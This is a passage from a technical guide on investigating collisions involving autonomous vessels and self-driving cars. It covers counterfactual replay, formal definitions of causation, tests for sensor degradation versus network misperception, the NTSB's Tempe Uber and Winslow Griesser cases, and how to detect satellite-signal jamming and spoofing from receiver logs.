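The investigator then follows the data through the control stack, comparing each stage with the outside timeline. At 60 seconds before impact, a person can see the boat in the image, on the correct bearing. The radar track also has it in the right place, moving west at about 8 knots. However, the label is "buoy", the planner used a speed of zero, and the predicted miss distance is 247 metres instead of zero. The label is the earliest wrong value, and the two later errors follow from it.

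Real logs are less tidy because every measurement is slightly wrong. A radar bearing half a degree out misplaces the boat by four metres at that range, which is harmless. The investigator needs to find the first error large enough to matter.

*ROCAS* (Feng, Ye and colleagues, 2024) automates this search for self-driving cars. The tool reproduces an accident in a simulator, then makes small changes to the surroundings until it finds a nearly identical run without an accident. It compares the messages between the software's modules in the two runs and calculates what share of the contents differs at each moment. It uses the first few seconds to measure how much the runs differ through noise alone, then looks for sudden jumps above that level and traces them back from the controls to the module where the first jump occurred. Baidu's Apollo driving software has 1,114 settings, and this step cut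 the number to search by 85.8 per cent on average. Without it, the tool failed to find the responsible setting within 12 hours.

A vessel would need different timings from those Feng and colleagues used. They trimmed their recordings to the last 30 seconds and linked a jump in one module to a jump in the next only if the two came within three seconds. In the invented collision, the network had mislabelled the boat for at least 275 seconds. A 30-second recording would contain the wrong label from its first frame, so the tool might treat the difference as normal. The recording has to start before the vessel first detected the boat.

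### Replaying the encounter

An early error may have made no difference to the outcome. Counterfactual replay tests this by re-running the recorded encounter with one element changed and checking whether the collision still happens.

The investigator first replays the encounter unchanged. If this replay doesn't reproduce the collision, it can't show what would have prevented it. The investigator then changes one element and runs the replay again. Recorded images and radar echoes are usable until the replayed vessel leaves its original path. After that, the sensors would have been somewhere else, so a simulator has to supply the vessel's motion and any new sensor data.

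For the invented collision, assume the vessel is about 60 metres long and turns 40 degrees to starboard. It takes 20 seconds to respond, simplified here to running straight for 20 seconds and then taking up the new course at once. The boat holds its course and speed. The formulas above then give a passing distance, measured between the centres of the two craft, of 3.25 metres for every second left when the new course takes effect. At this angle, the two craft touch if the passing distance is under about 20 metres.

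| What the investigator changes | Turn ordered before impact | Passing distance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 25 s | 16 m | Collision |
| A clean image replaces the recorded one | 25 s | 16 m | Collision |
| The true label replaces "buoy" | 90 s | 228 m | Clear |
| Another planner, which uses the tracked speed whatever the label | 90 s | 228 m | Clear |
| An attentive operator orders the turn | 60 s | 130 m | Clear |

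Substituting the clean image changes nothing because the lens was already clean, so the investigator can drop sensor degradation as a possible cause. Each of the last three changes prevents the collision, so the replay shows three places where the accident could have been stopped, not a single cause. The label was false, but the planner may have met its specification and the operator may never have received an alert. To decide which was at fault, the investigator has to compare each with what was required of it.

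Some changes, such as keeping the vessel in port, prevent a collision without explaining it. Feng and colleagues therefore require the smallest change that prevents the accident, and they reject any change of settings that alters the self-driving car's path before it reaches the scene. In 37 of the 144 simulated accidents they studied, Apollo mistook a slowly moving car for a static object, which resembles the buoy case. In the example they give, the other car was moving at 0.98 metres a second, and Apollo treated anything slower than 0.99 as still. Lowering that threshold to 0.50 prevented the collision.

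The 144 accidents fell into 12 types, and the tool found a setting responsible for ten of them. In the other two types, the software lacked a feature, such as a way of avoiding a car that approaches from the side, so there was no setting to correct. The tool also can't identify a faulty module in a system that uses a single network from sensors to steering. Replay can still show which object triggered the accident, but it shows little about why the software responded as it did.

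### Where the but-for test fails

The replays in the table apply the but-for test, under which a fault caused the collision if the collision wouldn't have happened without it. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) calls it perhaps the most widely used test of causation in tort cases, where courts decide who must pay for an injury. The test works for most accidents, but it has two well-known failures.

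One problem is overdetermination, where two causes are each sufficient, as in the earlier case of a buoy label combined with a 25-second TCPA limit. The test wrongly rules out both faults, because the vessel still turns at 25 seconds if the investigator corrects only one. Either fault alone causes that delay, the wrong label doing so through the predicted miss and the 15-second wait. When the investigator corrects both, the vessel turns at 90 seconds and clears the boat.

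The but-for test's other failure is pre-emption, where one cause acts and so stops another from acting. In a standard example used in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015), Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's gets there first. If Suzy hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle, so Suzy's throw fails the test even though it broke the bottle.

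At sea, this could happen when an operator takes over from the planner. Suppose the planner again has the 25-second limit, but the operator takes manual control 70 seconds before impact and holds the course until the vessel hits the boat. Without the takeover, the planner would have turned too late and hit the boat anyway. But the limit didn't contribute to the actual collision, because the planner wasn't in control.

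### Actual causation

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a definition of actual causation, meaning the cause of one particular event, to handle such cases. They describe the event with variables and with equations that state how each variable depends on the others. In the version that Halpern published in 2015, a fact or a combination of facts X is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

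1. X and the outcome both happened.
2. Changing X removes the outcome, if some set of other variables W may be held at the values they really had.
3. X contains nothing unnecessary, so no smaller part of it meets the first two conditions.

The second condition is the but-for test with an extra permission. In symbols, if X had the value x and W had the value w, there must be an alternative value x′ for which

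[X ← x′, W ← w] no collision

where the arrow means "set to". If W is empty, this is the ordinary but-for test.

In the takeover case, the investigator adds a variable for whether the planner's late turn took effect, which it didn't. If the investigator holds that variable at its real value and removes the operator's takeover, the collision doesn't happen, so the takeover was a cause. Because the operator was steering, correcting the planner's limit makes no difference whichever variables the investigator holds fixed, so the limit was not a cause. To know whether the late turn took effect, the investigator needs a record of who had control.

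The wrong label and the low limit would each have been enough to cause the accident, so neither passes the test alone, but the two together do. Halpern calls each of them part of a cause. His equivalent example is a forest fire that either lightning or an arsonist's match would have started alone. Earlier versions of the definition called each fault a cause by itself, because they allowed the investigator to imagine that the other fault had been absent.

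The answer also depends on which variables the investigator includes. Halpern shows that if the model of the fire also records whether the match alone, the lightning alone or both together burned the forest, the match and the lightning each become a full cause, even under his stricter definition. He considers this reasonable, since somebody who adds that detail presumably cares about how the fire happened. In an accident investigation, though, anyone with an interest in the result could influence it by choosing the variables, so investigators should settle the list before they see the replays.

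Philosophers still disagree about the definition of a cause. Dyrkolbotn argues in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) that the two main theories in this tradition violate a principle he draws from the ordinary meanings of "preemption" and "overdetermination". *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) describes later work by Beckers, who defines a cause as a necessary member of a set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. On that view, the wrong label and the low limit would both seem to be causes.

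An investigator can mostly ignore this dispute, because both faults stay on the list under all these accounts, whereas the simple but-for test would remove both. The investigator should therefore replay the encounter with faults corrected in combination as well as one at a time. Six suspected faults require 63 replays, including those that correct a single fault, which is feasible if each replay takes minutes.

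### Isolating errors in sensor fusion

Zhong, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Multi-sensor Fusion Errors in Advanced Driver-Assistance Systems*, used this kind of reasoning to isolate the role of one component in many crashes. They studied Openpilot, a commercial driver-assistance system that combines camera and radar measurements of the vehicle ahead. This combining, called sensor fusion, does the same job as the matching and merging in a vessel's tracker. They looked for crashes in which one sensor was right but the fusion software relied on the other, which was wrong.

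In one example, a cyclist cut in from the right, 2.9 metres ahead of the car. The radar measured the distance as 3.9 metres, but the camera software didn't register the cyclist. Openpilot's default rule discards everything ahead when the camera's confidence is 50 per cent or less, except at low speed and close range. The fusion software therefore reported an empty road, and the car accelerated into the cyclist.

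All the crashes took place in CARLA, a driving simulator. Zhong and colleagues used two roads, each with six other vehicles, and tested two fusion methods: Openpilot's default and a more mathematical one from the software company MathWorks. A search program varied the traffic, weather and light over ten rounds of 50 simulations. It favoured scenarios in which the car came close to the vehicle ahead while the fused measurement was wrong and at least one sensor was right.

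They then re-ran each crash once, replacing the fusion method for the last 2.5 seconds. The replacement always chose the sensor reading closest to the true value, which is available from the simulator. If the crash no longer happened, they attributed it to a fusion error. They found more than 150 of these errors.

The comparison is fair only if nothing else changed between the two runs. Zhong and colleagues drew a diagram of everything that could influence a crash and found one factor they couldn't control, the delay in messages between the simulator and Openpilot, which varied with how busy the computer was. They removed it by making the two programs wait for each other at every step. To check that they had missed nothing, they repeated 100 crashes and 100 runs without a crash, and all 200 ended the same way as before.

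This is a careful design. Zhong and colleagues argue that fresh data should only help Openpilot, so the errors they found are real. But because their method removes the delay, it can't find a crash that the delay caused. An investigator who removed message delays from a vessel's replay would likewise be unable to test whether those delays caused the accident.

Their replacement method also uses information that no real vehicle has. A crash that disappears shows that one of the sensors had good enough information, but a realistic fusion method might not have been able to identify which one. They therefore improved the MathWorks method so that it also tracks vehicles moving into the car's lane. The improved version avoided 137 of 182 distinct fusion errors, so most were avoidable in practice. Its success rate ranged from 50 to 86 per cent, depending on the road and the original method.

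The method can miss errors too. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that a different fusion method might have prevented a crash that their replacement didn't. The method would also miss a fusion error if something else, such as faulty brakes, was enough to cause the crash. The choice of 2.5 seconds also affects how many errors it finds. In one comparison, replacing the fusion method 1.5 seconds before the crash found an average of 49 distinct errors, and replacing it 3.5 seconds before found 58, because the car had more time to recover. On a vessel that needs 20 seconds to respond to its rudder, the investigator would have to make the change at least a minute before impact.

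### How far to trust a replay

The simulated vessel may turn faster or slower than the real one. Menges and Rasheed (2024) note in *Digital Twin for Autonomous Surface Vessels* that physics-based ship models rest on simplifying assumptions and may not be perfectly accurate. Suppose the invented vessel really takes 25 seconds to respond instead of 20. A turn ordered at 90 seconds still clears the boat, by 211 metres instead of 228. A turn ordered at 30 seconds clears it by 32 metres in the original model, but the distance falls to 16 metres in the corrected one, which is a collision. The replay is therefore good evidence that the wrong label mattered, but it doesn't reliably show the last moment at which a turn would have worked. An investigator can reduce the error by comparing the model with the vessel's recorded turns, including the one just before the impact.

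People in the other craft are harder to model. *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (2025) describes crash simulations in which the other car follows a fixed path, whatever the automated car does. The table above makes the same assumption about the motor boat. But if the vessel had turned at 60 seconds, the boat's driver might have seen it and stopped in alarm. If the boat stops at once, it stays in front of the turning vessel, and the passing distance falls from 130 metres to about 30. An attentive operator would probably correct the turn, but the margin is much thinner than in the table. The investigator should repeat each replay with several plausible reactions, including the boat slowing, stopping or turning either way.

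The same replay can also end differently from one run to the next. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) reports significant variation between CARLA runs with the same starting conditions and events. Estimates of how often this changes the result differ widely. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) puts it at 1 to 5 per cent of tests, depending on the definition of failure. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) cites a study by Osikowicz and colleagues in which a third of CARLA driving scenarios were potentially unreliable. Timing differences already affect the vessel's own software. A simulator's physics calculations and image rendering can vary too, according to *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026).

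A single replay can therefore avoid a collision by luck. If the unchanged encounter ends in a collision in only 70 per cent of runs, a change that does nothing will appear to prevent the collision 30 per cent of the time. Five runs in a row without a collision would happen by luck about once in 400 attempts, so repeating the replay solves the problem if the investigator has time. In *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025), CARLA scenarios averaged about 13 minutes each. At that speed, running all 63 combinations of six faults 20 times each would take more than 11 days on one computer.

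Another check is to use two simulators. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) proposes giving more weight to tests that end the same way in both. This helps with errors found in only one simulator, but two ship simulators that use the same hull model will share that model's errors.

Finally, a change may prevent the collision by hiding a fault somewhere else. Suppose the investigator leaves the buoy label alone and raises the planner's 165-metre limit to 400 metres. The predicted miss now falls below the limit 97 seconds before impact, and the vessel turns at 82 seconds. Because the motor boat to its right is still labelled a buoy, the vessel turns to port and passes about 240 metres ahead of the boat. This avoids the collision, but the vessel crosses the boat's bow, which Rule 15 requires it to avoid where it can. On later voyages it will also swerve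 around every real buoy within 400 metres, and the network will still mistake boats for buoys.

Feng and colleagues report a similar case, in which a car stopped suddenly because its network had picked out the wrong traffic light. The tool prevented the stop by raising the confidence needed for braking from 10 to 90 per cent, but a car with this setting might drive through a real red light if the network was only 80 per cent sure of it. When they tested their new settings on 200 slightly altered versions of the original scenes, the cars completed more of their journeys. Those versions may not include such a red light, however, and Feng and colleagues accept that a person still has to examine each setting to understand the accident. For the vessel, a better test would be to replay weeks of ordinary voyages with the new limit and count the unnecessary turns.

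## Testing for degraded sensors and for misperception

A replay can show that a wrong label led to the collision, but not why the network produced that label. The cause may be sensor degradation (a poor image) or misperception (a good image misread), and the two need different repairs. If the cause was a dirty lens, retraining the network will probably not prevent the same accident from happening again.

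### The traces a faulty sensor leaves

Most sensor faults last longer than the accident. Salt builds up over hours and fog covers miles of sea, so an investigator can look for both in recordings from before and after the encounter.

| Fault | Before | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salt on a lens | A blurred patch grows in one part of the image | The boat fades as it passes behind the patch | Residue on the lens until somebody rinses it |
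| Glare | White, featureless areas on headings near the sun | The same around the boat | Clear images once the vessel turns away |
| Fog | Distant objects fade first, in every camera | Low contrast, improving as the boat approaches | Weather records and other ships' logs |
| Darkness | Long exposures and high amplification | A grainy or smeared boat | The same result at the same hour another night |
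| Sea clutter | Dense radar echoes at short range | The boat's echo comes and goes among them | Wind and wave records |
| Wrong radar settings | Small buoys missing from the picture | No echo, or a late one | The logged settings |
| Weak echo from a small hull | Other objects look normal | A faint echo from this boat only | The same in a trial with a similar boat |
| Lidar in spray or fog | Many returns close to the sensor, few beyond | Few or no points on the boat | Normal returns in clear air |

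An investigator can find salt on a camera lens by averaging several hundred frames of old footage. The sea and sky blur into smooth tones, while a mark on the lens stays in one place and stands out. Averages from each hour of the voyage show when the mark appeared and whether it covered the boat.

An almanac can rule out some claims of glare. The motor boat in the invented collision was on a true bearing of 034 degrees. At 45 degrees north, the sun never rises further north than about 055 degrees, so the sun can't have been directly behind the boat. It could still have spoiled the image, because salt on the camera scatters light even when the sun is well to one side.

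Fog reduces contrast with distance in a way that the investigator can calculate. Feng, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Gap Between Image Restoration and Navigational Safety in Hazy Conditions*, use a standard formula:

contrast remaining = e^(−3.912 × d/V)

Here d is the distance to the object and V is the visibility, the distance at which the object keeps only 2 per cent of its contrast, the least the human eye can detect. In a visibility of 1,000 metres, the motor boat would keep about 18 per cent of its contrast 60 seconds before impact, when it was 445 metres away. In a visibility of 300 metres, it would stay below the 2 per cent limit until 40 seconds before impact. Fog could have hidden the boat from a person 60 seconds before impact only if visibility was under 445 metres, and a weather station or another ship nearby would probably have recorded fog that thick.

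With radar, the investigator has to separate a poor measurement from a poor setting. If the gain, which is the amplification applied to echoes, is too low, weak echoes disappear, and if it is too high, noise fills the picture. A separate sea-clutter control lowers the gain at short range, where waves return the strongest echoes, and it can remove a small boat along with the waves. If the boat appears in the raw echoes but not in the processed picture, the processing removed it.

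Investigators can compare the boat with small navigation buoys, whose positions are on the chart. If the radar showed buoys at 900 metres in the same sea, waves are less likely to explain why it did not show the boat. Some vessels also carry both common types of marine radar, X-band and S-band. According to Liu and colleagues, S-band radar works better in bad weather because of its longer wavelength, but it resolves distance only to 10 to 30 metres, compared with 1 to 15 metres for X-band. If the boat disappeared from the X-band picture in heavy rain but stayed on the S-band one, rain is the likely reason.

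Lidar measures distance with laser pulses, to within about two centimetres. Liu and colleagues list rain, snow, haze, strong light and reflections off the water among the things that interfere with it. Its range is also short. The two craft in the invented collision close at 7.4 metres a second, so a lidar with a 100-metre range would first detect the boat about 13 seconds before impact. The lack of a lidar detection before then would not indicate a fault.

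### The salt-crusted camera on *Winslow Griesser*

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) had to work with footage from a dirty camera when it investigated a collision between two crewed vessels off Puerto Rico on 8 August 2022. NTSB's *Collision between US Coast Guard Cutter Winslow Griesser and Center-console Boat Desakata* (2023) reports that the 47-metre cutter was heading west at 29 knots when it hit *Desakata*, a seven-metre fibreglass fishing boat heading north at about 5 knots. The cutter split the boat in two and killed one of the two brothers aboard. The watch on the bridge didn't realise they had hit anything until a crewmember reported wreckage drifting past.

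A camera high on the cutter's mast recorded the boat through a salt-crusted lens for the last 19 seconds before the collision. The boat seems to disappear and reappear among the waves a few times. At their speeds, the two vessels would have closed about 290 metres in that time. The boat was roughly 10 degrees off the bow, the angle those speeds would produce on a collision course, so the footage helps to confirm the courses.

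The footage can't establish that the salt hid the boat until then, because waves may also have hidden it. The combined seas were about 1.8 metres high, and the sides of the boat rose only 0.8 metres above the water. Fog is easier to rule out, because the crew logged nine miles of visibility and a weather satellite recorded clear conditions. An investigator could separate the effect of salt from that of waves by checking how far away the camera had shown other small objects, such as buoys, since the cutter left San Juan.

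The NTSB named both crews' failure to keep a proper lookout as the probable cause of this accident. It calculated that the boat's hull should have been visible from the bridge at about five miles on a clear day, though perhaps only intermittently in those seas. The salt didn't cause the accident, since the bridge team was supposed to keep watch by eye and radar. On an uncrewed vessel, a camera in the same condition might have been the main lookout.

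The NTSB couldn't determine whether the cutter's radar failed to detect *Desakata* or the crew overlooked its echo. The cutter had two radars but no voyage data recorder, and the commanding officer and both people on watch declined to be interviewed. The radars may have missed the boat because small fibreglass hulls are weak targets, especially when they drop behind each swell, and *Desakata* had no radar reflector.

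### Judging the recorded image

If the sensor seems sound, the investigator can ask experienced lookouts whether they see a boat in the raw frame. The lookouts shouldn't know about the accident, because someone who knows where the boat was can find it in a smudge. They should also see the frame mixed in with others that contain no boat.

The lookouts should also see the image at the size that reached the network. Sixty seconds before impact, the motor boat is about 19 pixels wide in the high-definition image. If the software shrinks each image from 1,920 pixels across to 640, the boat is about 6 pixels wide. A person may easily recognise it in the original but not in the smaller version. In that case, the lens was clean and the network may have done as well as a person could with the smaller image, but the designer had set the software to discard detail the network needed.

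Next, the investigator runs the stored frame through the exact version of the network that was on board. If the result doesn't match the logged label and confidence score, the test differs in some way from the original run, perhaps because compression altered the stored frame. If the network again returns "buoy" with nearly the same score, the error is repeatable and the investigator can experiment with it.

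The most informative experiment is to change the image step by step and note where the label changes. Liu and colleagues give formulas for adding haze, rain, snow and darkness to a clean image. For haze, the new brightness g of each pixel is

g = f × t + A × (1 − t)

where f is the original brightness, A is the brightness of the haze and t is the share of light that gets through. The investigator can start with a clean image of a similar boat and lower t gradually to its level on the day. If the label changes from "motor boat" to "buoy" along the way, haze is a plausible cause. If the clean image already produces "buoy", haze isn't needed to explain the error.

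Removing haze or salt from the recorded image is less reliable, because restoration software can add detail that the camera never captured.

Feng, Peng and colleagues used a simulator to produce 12,312 images of ships in graded haze, with visibilities from 300 to 4,000 metres. At each visibility level, they measured the accuracy of a detector trained on real ships. An investigator can use the resulting curve to estimate accuracy from visibility, or visibility from accuracy. For example, if the detector scores 0.60 at 1,000 metres and 0.70 at 1,300 metres, a set of images on which it scores 0.65 has an effective visibility of 1,150 metres. Ordinary image-quality scores can't provide this figure, because they measure how natural an image looks or how closely it matches a clean one.

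The curve describes large sets of images, so it can't establish whether the detector should have found one particular boat. Feng, Peng and colleagues also assume that accuracy rises steadily with visibility, which may not hold for other kinds of degradation. *Raw Imagery Impacting Your AI* (2026) reports tests of three ship detectors on simulated overhead images, in which accuracy did not always fall as blur or noise increased. An investigator who tests only a clean image and a badly degraded one could miss a failure in between.

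### Looking for the same mistake elsewhere

Once the investigator knows that the network misread a usable image, the next step is to check whether it often does so. A network computes a list of numbers from each image before assigning a label, and it usually handles images with similar lists in similar ways. The investigator can therefore search the training data for the images whose lists are closest to that of the accident frame. The search might show that the data contained very few motor boats at that angle and distance, or that somebody had labelled several as buoys.

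This suggests a cause but doesn't prove it. Stronger evidence would come from correcting the labels, retraining the network several times and running the accident frame through each new version. Training involves chance, so a single retrained network might give the right label by luck.

Labelling errors can substantially affect a detector's score. Kiefer, Augustin and colleagues (2026), in *4th Workshop on Maritime Computer Vision (MaCVi)*, describe a contest to detect vessels and navigational objects in thermal images. They scored entries by average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and reflects missed objects, false alarms and how accurately the detector places its boxes. One team raised its score by 0.027 by correcting inconsistent labels on wind turbines, the largest improvement from any single technique.

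The best entry scored 0.487. Small objects were the main difficulty, and 63.4 per cent of the objects were smaller than 32 by 32 pixels. The winner combined six networks and took roughly 100 seconds per image on a powerful processor, so the invented vessel would have hit the boat before the processing finished. The organisers' simpler detector processed about 32 images a second but scored only 0.314. The best published result is therefore a poor guide to what a detector on a small vessel can achieve.

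An overall score can also hide the relevant weakness. In another of the workshop's contests, which used images taken from uncrewed boats, the method with the highest overall score got 95.4 out of 100 for water, sky and fixed obstacles but 43.0 for boats, buoys, swimmers and other moving obstacles.

For the invented collision, the investigator needs the error rate on scenes with a similar boat, distance, angle, light and sea. Suppose the vessel's logs contain 80 such encounters and the network labelled the boat a buoy in 12 of them. That would be a regular weakness that the owner could have discovered before the accident. Even with no errors in 80 encounters, the true rate could be nearly 4 per cent. The investigator should count encounters rather than frames, because at ten frames a second the network can mislabel one boat 2,750 times in 275 seconds.

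### Out-of-distribution scores

An out-of-distribution score measures how much an image differs from the ones used in training. A simple version compares each number zᵢ in the network's list with its average μᵢ over the training images, in units of its usual spread σᵢ:

score = √[((z₁ − μ₁)/σ₁)² + ((z₂ − μ₂)/σ₂)² + …]

Someone has to choose the score above which an image counts as unusual. If 5 per cent of ordinary images score above it, a camera running at ten frames a second will produce about 30 false alarms a minute. A single high score is therefore weak evidence of a problem, but scores that stay high throughout the encounter deserve attention.

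How the anomaly score changes over time helps to explain what was unusual. Kalogeropoulos, Sovatzidi and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Failure Prediction and Prevention in Maritime*, distinguish low-level sensory anomalies from high-level semantic ones, which concern the content of the data. Salt on the lens should raise the score even when the camera shows only empty sea, whereas an unfamiliar type of boat should raise it only while the boat is in view.

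Even then, the investigator should check how the network performed on other images with equally high scores. If it labelled nearly all of them correctly, the image's unusualness wasn't enough to cause the error. A low score doesn't rule out a network error, since the network can mislabel an ordinary boat.

The logs may also contain out-of-distribution warnings unrelated to the cameras. *Digital Twin-based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Autonomous Vessels* (2025) describes a method that predicts a vessel's own future state and warns if that state will be abnormal. The method performed better than two alternatives in most tests, but its performance varied with noise and between vessels, so a warning limit that suits one vessel may not suit another.

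### What heat maps can and can't explain

Suppliers may offer a heat map to explain why the network chose a label. It colours the parts of the image that most affected the result. Some methods estimate how much the score for "buoy" would change if each pixel changed slightly, while others cover one patch of the image at a time and measure the drop in score. A heat map can expose an obvious problem. If the colours are concentrated on a patch of salt instead of the boat, the network was probably relying on the wrong part of the image.

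But heat maps are weak evidence of cause, because they show where the important pixels were, not how the network used them. The maps for "buoy" and "motor boat" may both highlight the same hull. The maps are also often coarse, because the last layer of many networks uses a grid with cells 32 pixels across, and a boat 19 pixels wide can fit inside a single cell. Different methods can also produce different maps from the same image, so a supplier can choose the most reassuring one.

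The investigator can test the method by replacing the network's trained weights with random numbers and redrawing the map. If the new map is almost the same, the original was mostly outlining shapes in the image, and the investigator can learn little from it about what the network had learned.

A heat map is more useful for choosing the next experiment. If it highlights an orange canopy on the motor boat, the investigator can recolour the canopy and run the frame through the network again. If the label changes to "motor boat", the colour probably mattered, though a clumsy edit might change the label for other reasons.

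### The Tempe crash

The best-documented case of misperception is a car accident. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself, with one operator at the wheel, hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB used the car's records to trace the accident from the first detection to the late attempt to slow down.

The radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, and the lidar detected her 0.4 seconds later. The system reported no sensor failures, and Uber had recalibrated the sensors five days before the crash. Police also drove the same car, under the same lighting, towards an officer who stood in for the woman. The driver could see the officer from 637 feet (194 metres), almost ten seconds away at the car's speed before the crash. An investigator with only the forward video might have blamed the dark, because the woman appears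 in it only about two seconds before impact.

The system's log showed what happened after the first detection:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | Planned action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None for the woman |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | None for the woman |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None for the woman |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None for the woman |
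| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane | None for the woman |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None for the woman |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None for the woman |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Hold back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Sound an alert and slow gradually |

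The software predicted an object's path from its previous positions and from a goal that depended on its label. For a vehicle, the usual goal was to follow its lane. When the label changed, the software no longer used the earlier positions. If the new label was "other", there was no goal either, so the software treated the object as stationary. As a woman walked steadily across the road, her label kept changing, and each time the software treated her as a new object with no past movement. When a label lasted a little longer, the software predicted that she would travel along the adjacent lane, which was still outside the car's path.

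The wrong labels were misperception, but they became dangerous because a design rule discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions. If the software had kept those positions, it might have predicted that she would cross the car's lane, whatever label it gave her. The right label alone might not have been enough, because the software assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could predict a crossing from their measured speed, but only if it kept detecting them as pedestrians.

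The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. By design, it then delayed braking for a second so that it could check the hazard or the operator could take over. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent, unnecessary manoeuvres. The software didn't alert the operator when the delay began. When the delay ended, braking within the software's limit of 7 metres per second squared could no longer prevent the collision. The software wasn't designed to brake hard just to reduce the force of an impact, and the car hit the woman at 39 miles an hour.

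By the time the delay began, the car could no longer avoid her within those limits. The recorded speeds suggest that, ignoring any lag in the brakes, it could have stopped within the same limits with several metres to spare if it had started braking 2.6 seconds before impact. It did not brake then because it was still predicting her path incorrectly.

The NTSB could establish all this because Uber supplied timestamped records of the labels, predicted paths, planned actions and vehicle movements, along with a playback of the sensor data. Investigators checked the car's movements against Volvo's recorders and knew the software version. They also needed to understand the software's design to explain why the log showed a "stationary" prediction after a change of label.

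Two later claims about what would have prevented the crash are harder to judge. Uber's software had switched off Volvo's emergency braking. In Volvo's simulations, that system avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles an hour in the other three, but Volvo assumed ideal sensors. Fortune (2019) reports that Uber told NTSB its revised software would have identified her and started braking more than four seconds before impact. The revised software kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed, but Uber had made many other changes too, so we can't tell from its claim which of them would have saved her.

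NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road while distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision of its operators among the contributing factors.

### When mild degradation confuses a network

Sometimes the image is slightly poor and the network was never trained on images like it. Suppose a little salt on the camera blurs the outline of the motor boat. Every lookout still recognises the boat, but the network labels it a buoy. The investigator's standard for a usable image determines whether this counts as degradation or misperception.

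No single standard suits every network. *Raw Imagery Impacting Your AI* tested three detectors and found no sudden breakdown under small or moderate degradation. The detectors failed most consistently when severe blur and noise occurred together. Salt on a camera at dusk is a similar combination, so an investigator who tests salt and darkness separately may wrongly rule out both.

Kiefer and colleagues found that the method with the best overall score on images from uncrewed boats was not the best at night or in heavy reflections. Two other entries did better in those conditions, probably because their networks had first been trained on much larger image collections. In the thermal-image contest, a filter that increases contrast helped strong detectors but slightly harmed weaker ones.

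The investigator can separate the two contributions by changing the image and the network in turn, assuming that nobody altered the image on purpose. The clean image could come from a second camera with a similar view. The results might look like this:

| Image | Network | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Light salt | Original | Buoy |
| Clean | Original | Motor boat |
| Light salt | Retrained with salted images | Motor boat |
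| Clean | Retrained with salted images | Motor boat |

Either a clean lens or a better-trained network would have prevented the error, so the dirty lens and the network's training both pass the but-for test. The investigator must then compare each with what was required. If the supplier promised in writing that the network would work with light salt on the lens, the network fell short. If the manual required a daily rinse and nobody had cleaned the lens for a week, the maintenance fell short. If neither the supplier's document nor the manual mentions salt, there was no agreed standard for how clean the lens had to be.

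## Testing for spoofing, jamming and manipulated images

The comparison of a salted lens with an undertrained network was based on the assumption that nobody had altered the image on purpose. An investigator has to check that assumption, and also check whether anyone interfered with the radio signals that supply the vessel's own position and the positions of other craft. Jamming drowns out satellite signals with noise, so the receiver usually loses its position, whereas a spoofed receiver keeps reporting a wrong position.

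An investigator who suspects spoofing or jamming has to establish separately that interference occurred, that it caused the accident, and that a particular party meant it to. Interference often leaves good evidence because it affects receivers and other ships in recognisable ways. To show that it caused the accident, the investigator needs the vessel's own records and a replay with the true signal restored. Evidence of who did it, and why, usually comes from other sources, such as a military test schedule or a direction-finding station that located the transmitter.

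### Traces in the receiver

Satellite signals are weaker than the receiver's own background noise by the time they reach a ship. The receiver amplifies whatever arrives at the antenna until the total power reaches a set level, and many receivers can log the amount of amplification, called the gain. In normal use the gain hardly changes, but it drops if somebody transmits on the same frequency, because more power reaches the antenna.

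Both jamming and spoofing can lower the receiver's gain, so the investigator also checks the strength of each satellite's signal relative to the noise. Jamming lowers this ratio for every satellite at once, while spoofing leaves it normal or raises it. Signals from real satellites near the horizon are usually weaker than signals from those overhead, whereas false signals from a single transmitter tend to have similar strengths and to fade together when the vessel turns.

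A sudden jump in the receiver's clock error can also be evidence of spoofing. A receiver calculates the time along with its position, and a timing error of one microsecond is equivalent to 300 metres of distance. The clock error normally drifts smoothly, but it can jump by several microseconds when false signals take over slightly out of step with the real ones. Nobody aboard would notice such a small change. Some receivers correct their own clocks in steps of exactly a millisecond, so the investigator should first find out what is normal for that model.

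| Record | Jamming | Spoofing | Faulty receiver or cable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain | Falls | Usually falls, perhaps only slightly | Steady, or rises if the cable is damaged |
| Signal strength | Falls for every satellite | Normal or high, often uniform | Low, with no fall in gain |
| Clock error | Drifts or disappears | May jump | Erratic |
| Position | Missing, frozen or jumping | Believable but false, or absurd | Missing, frozen or jumping |
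| Ships nearby | The same trouble at the same time | Often the same false position or pattern | Normal |

### Traces on other ships

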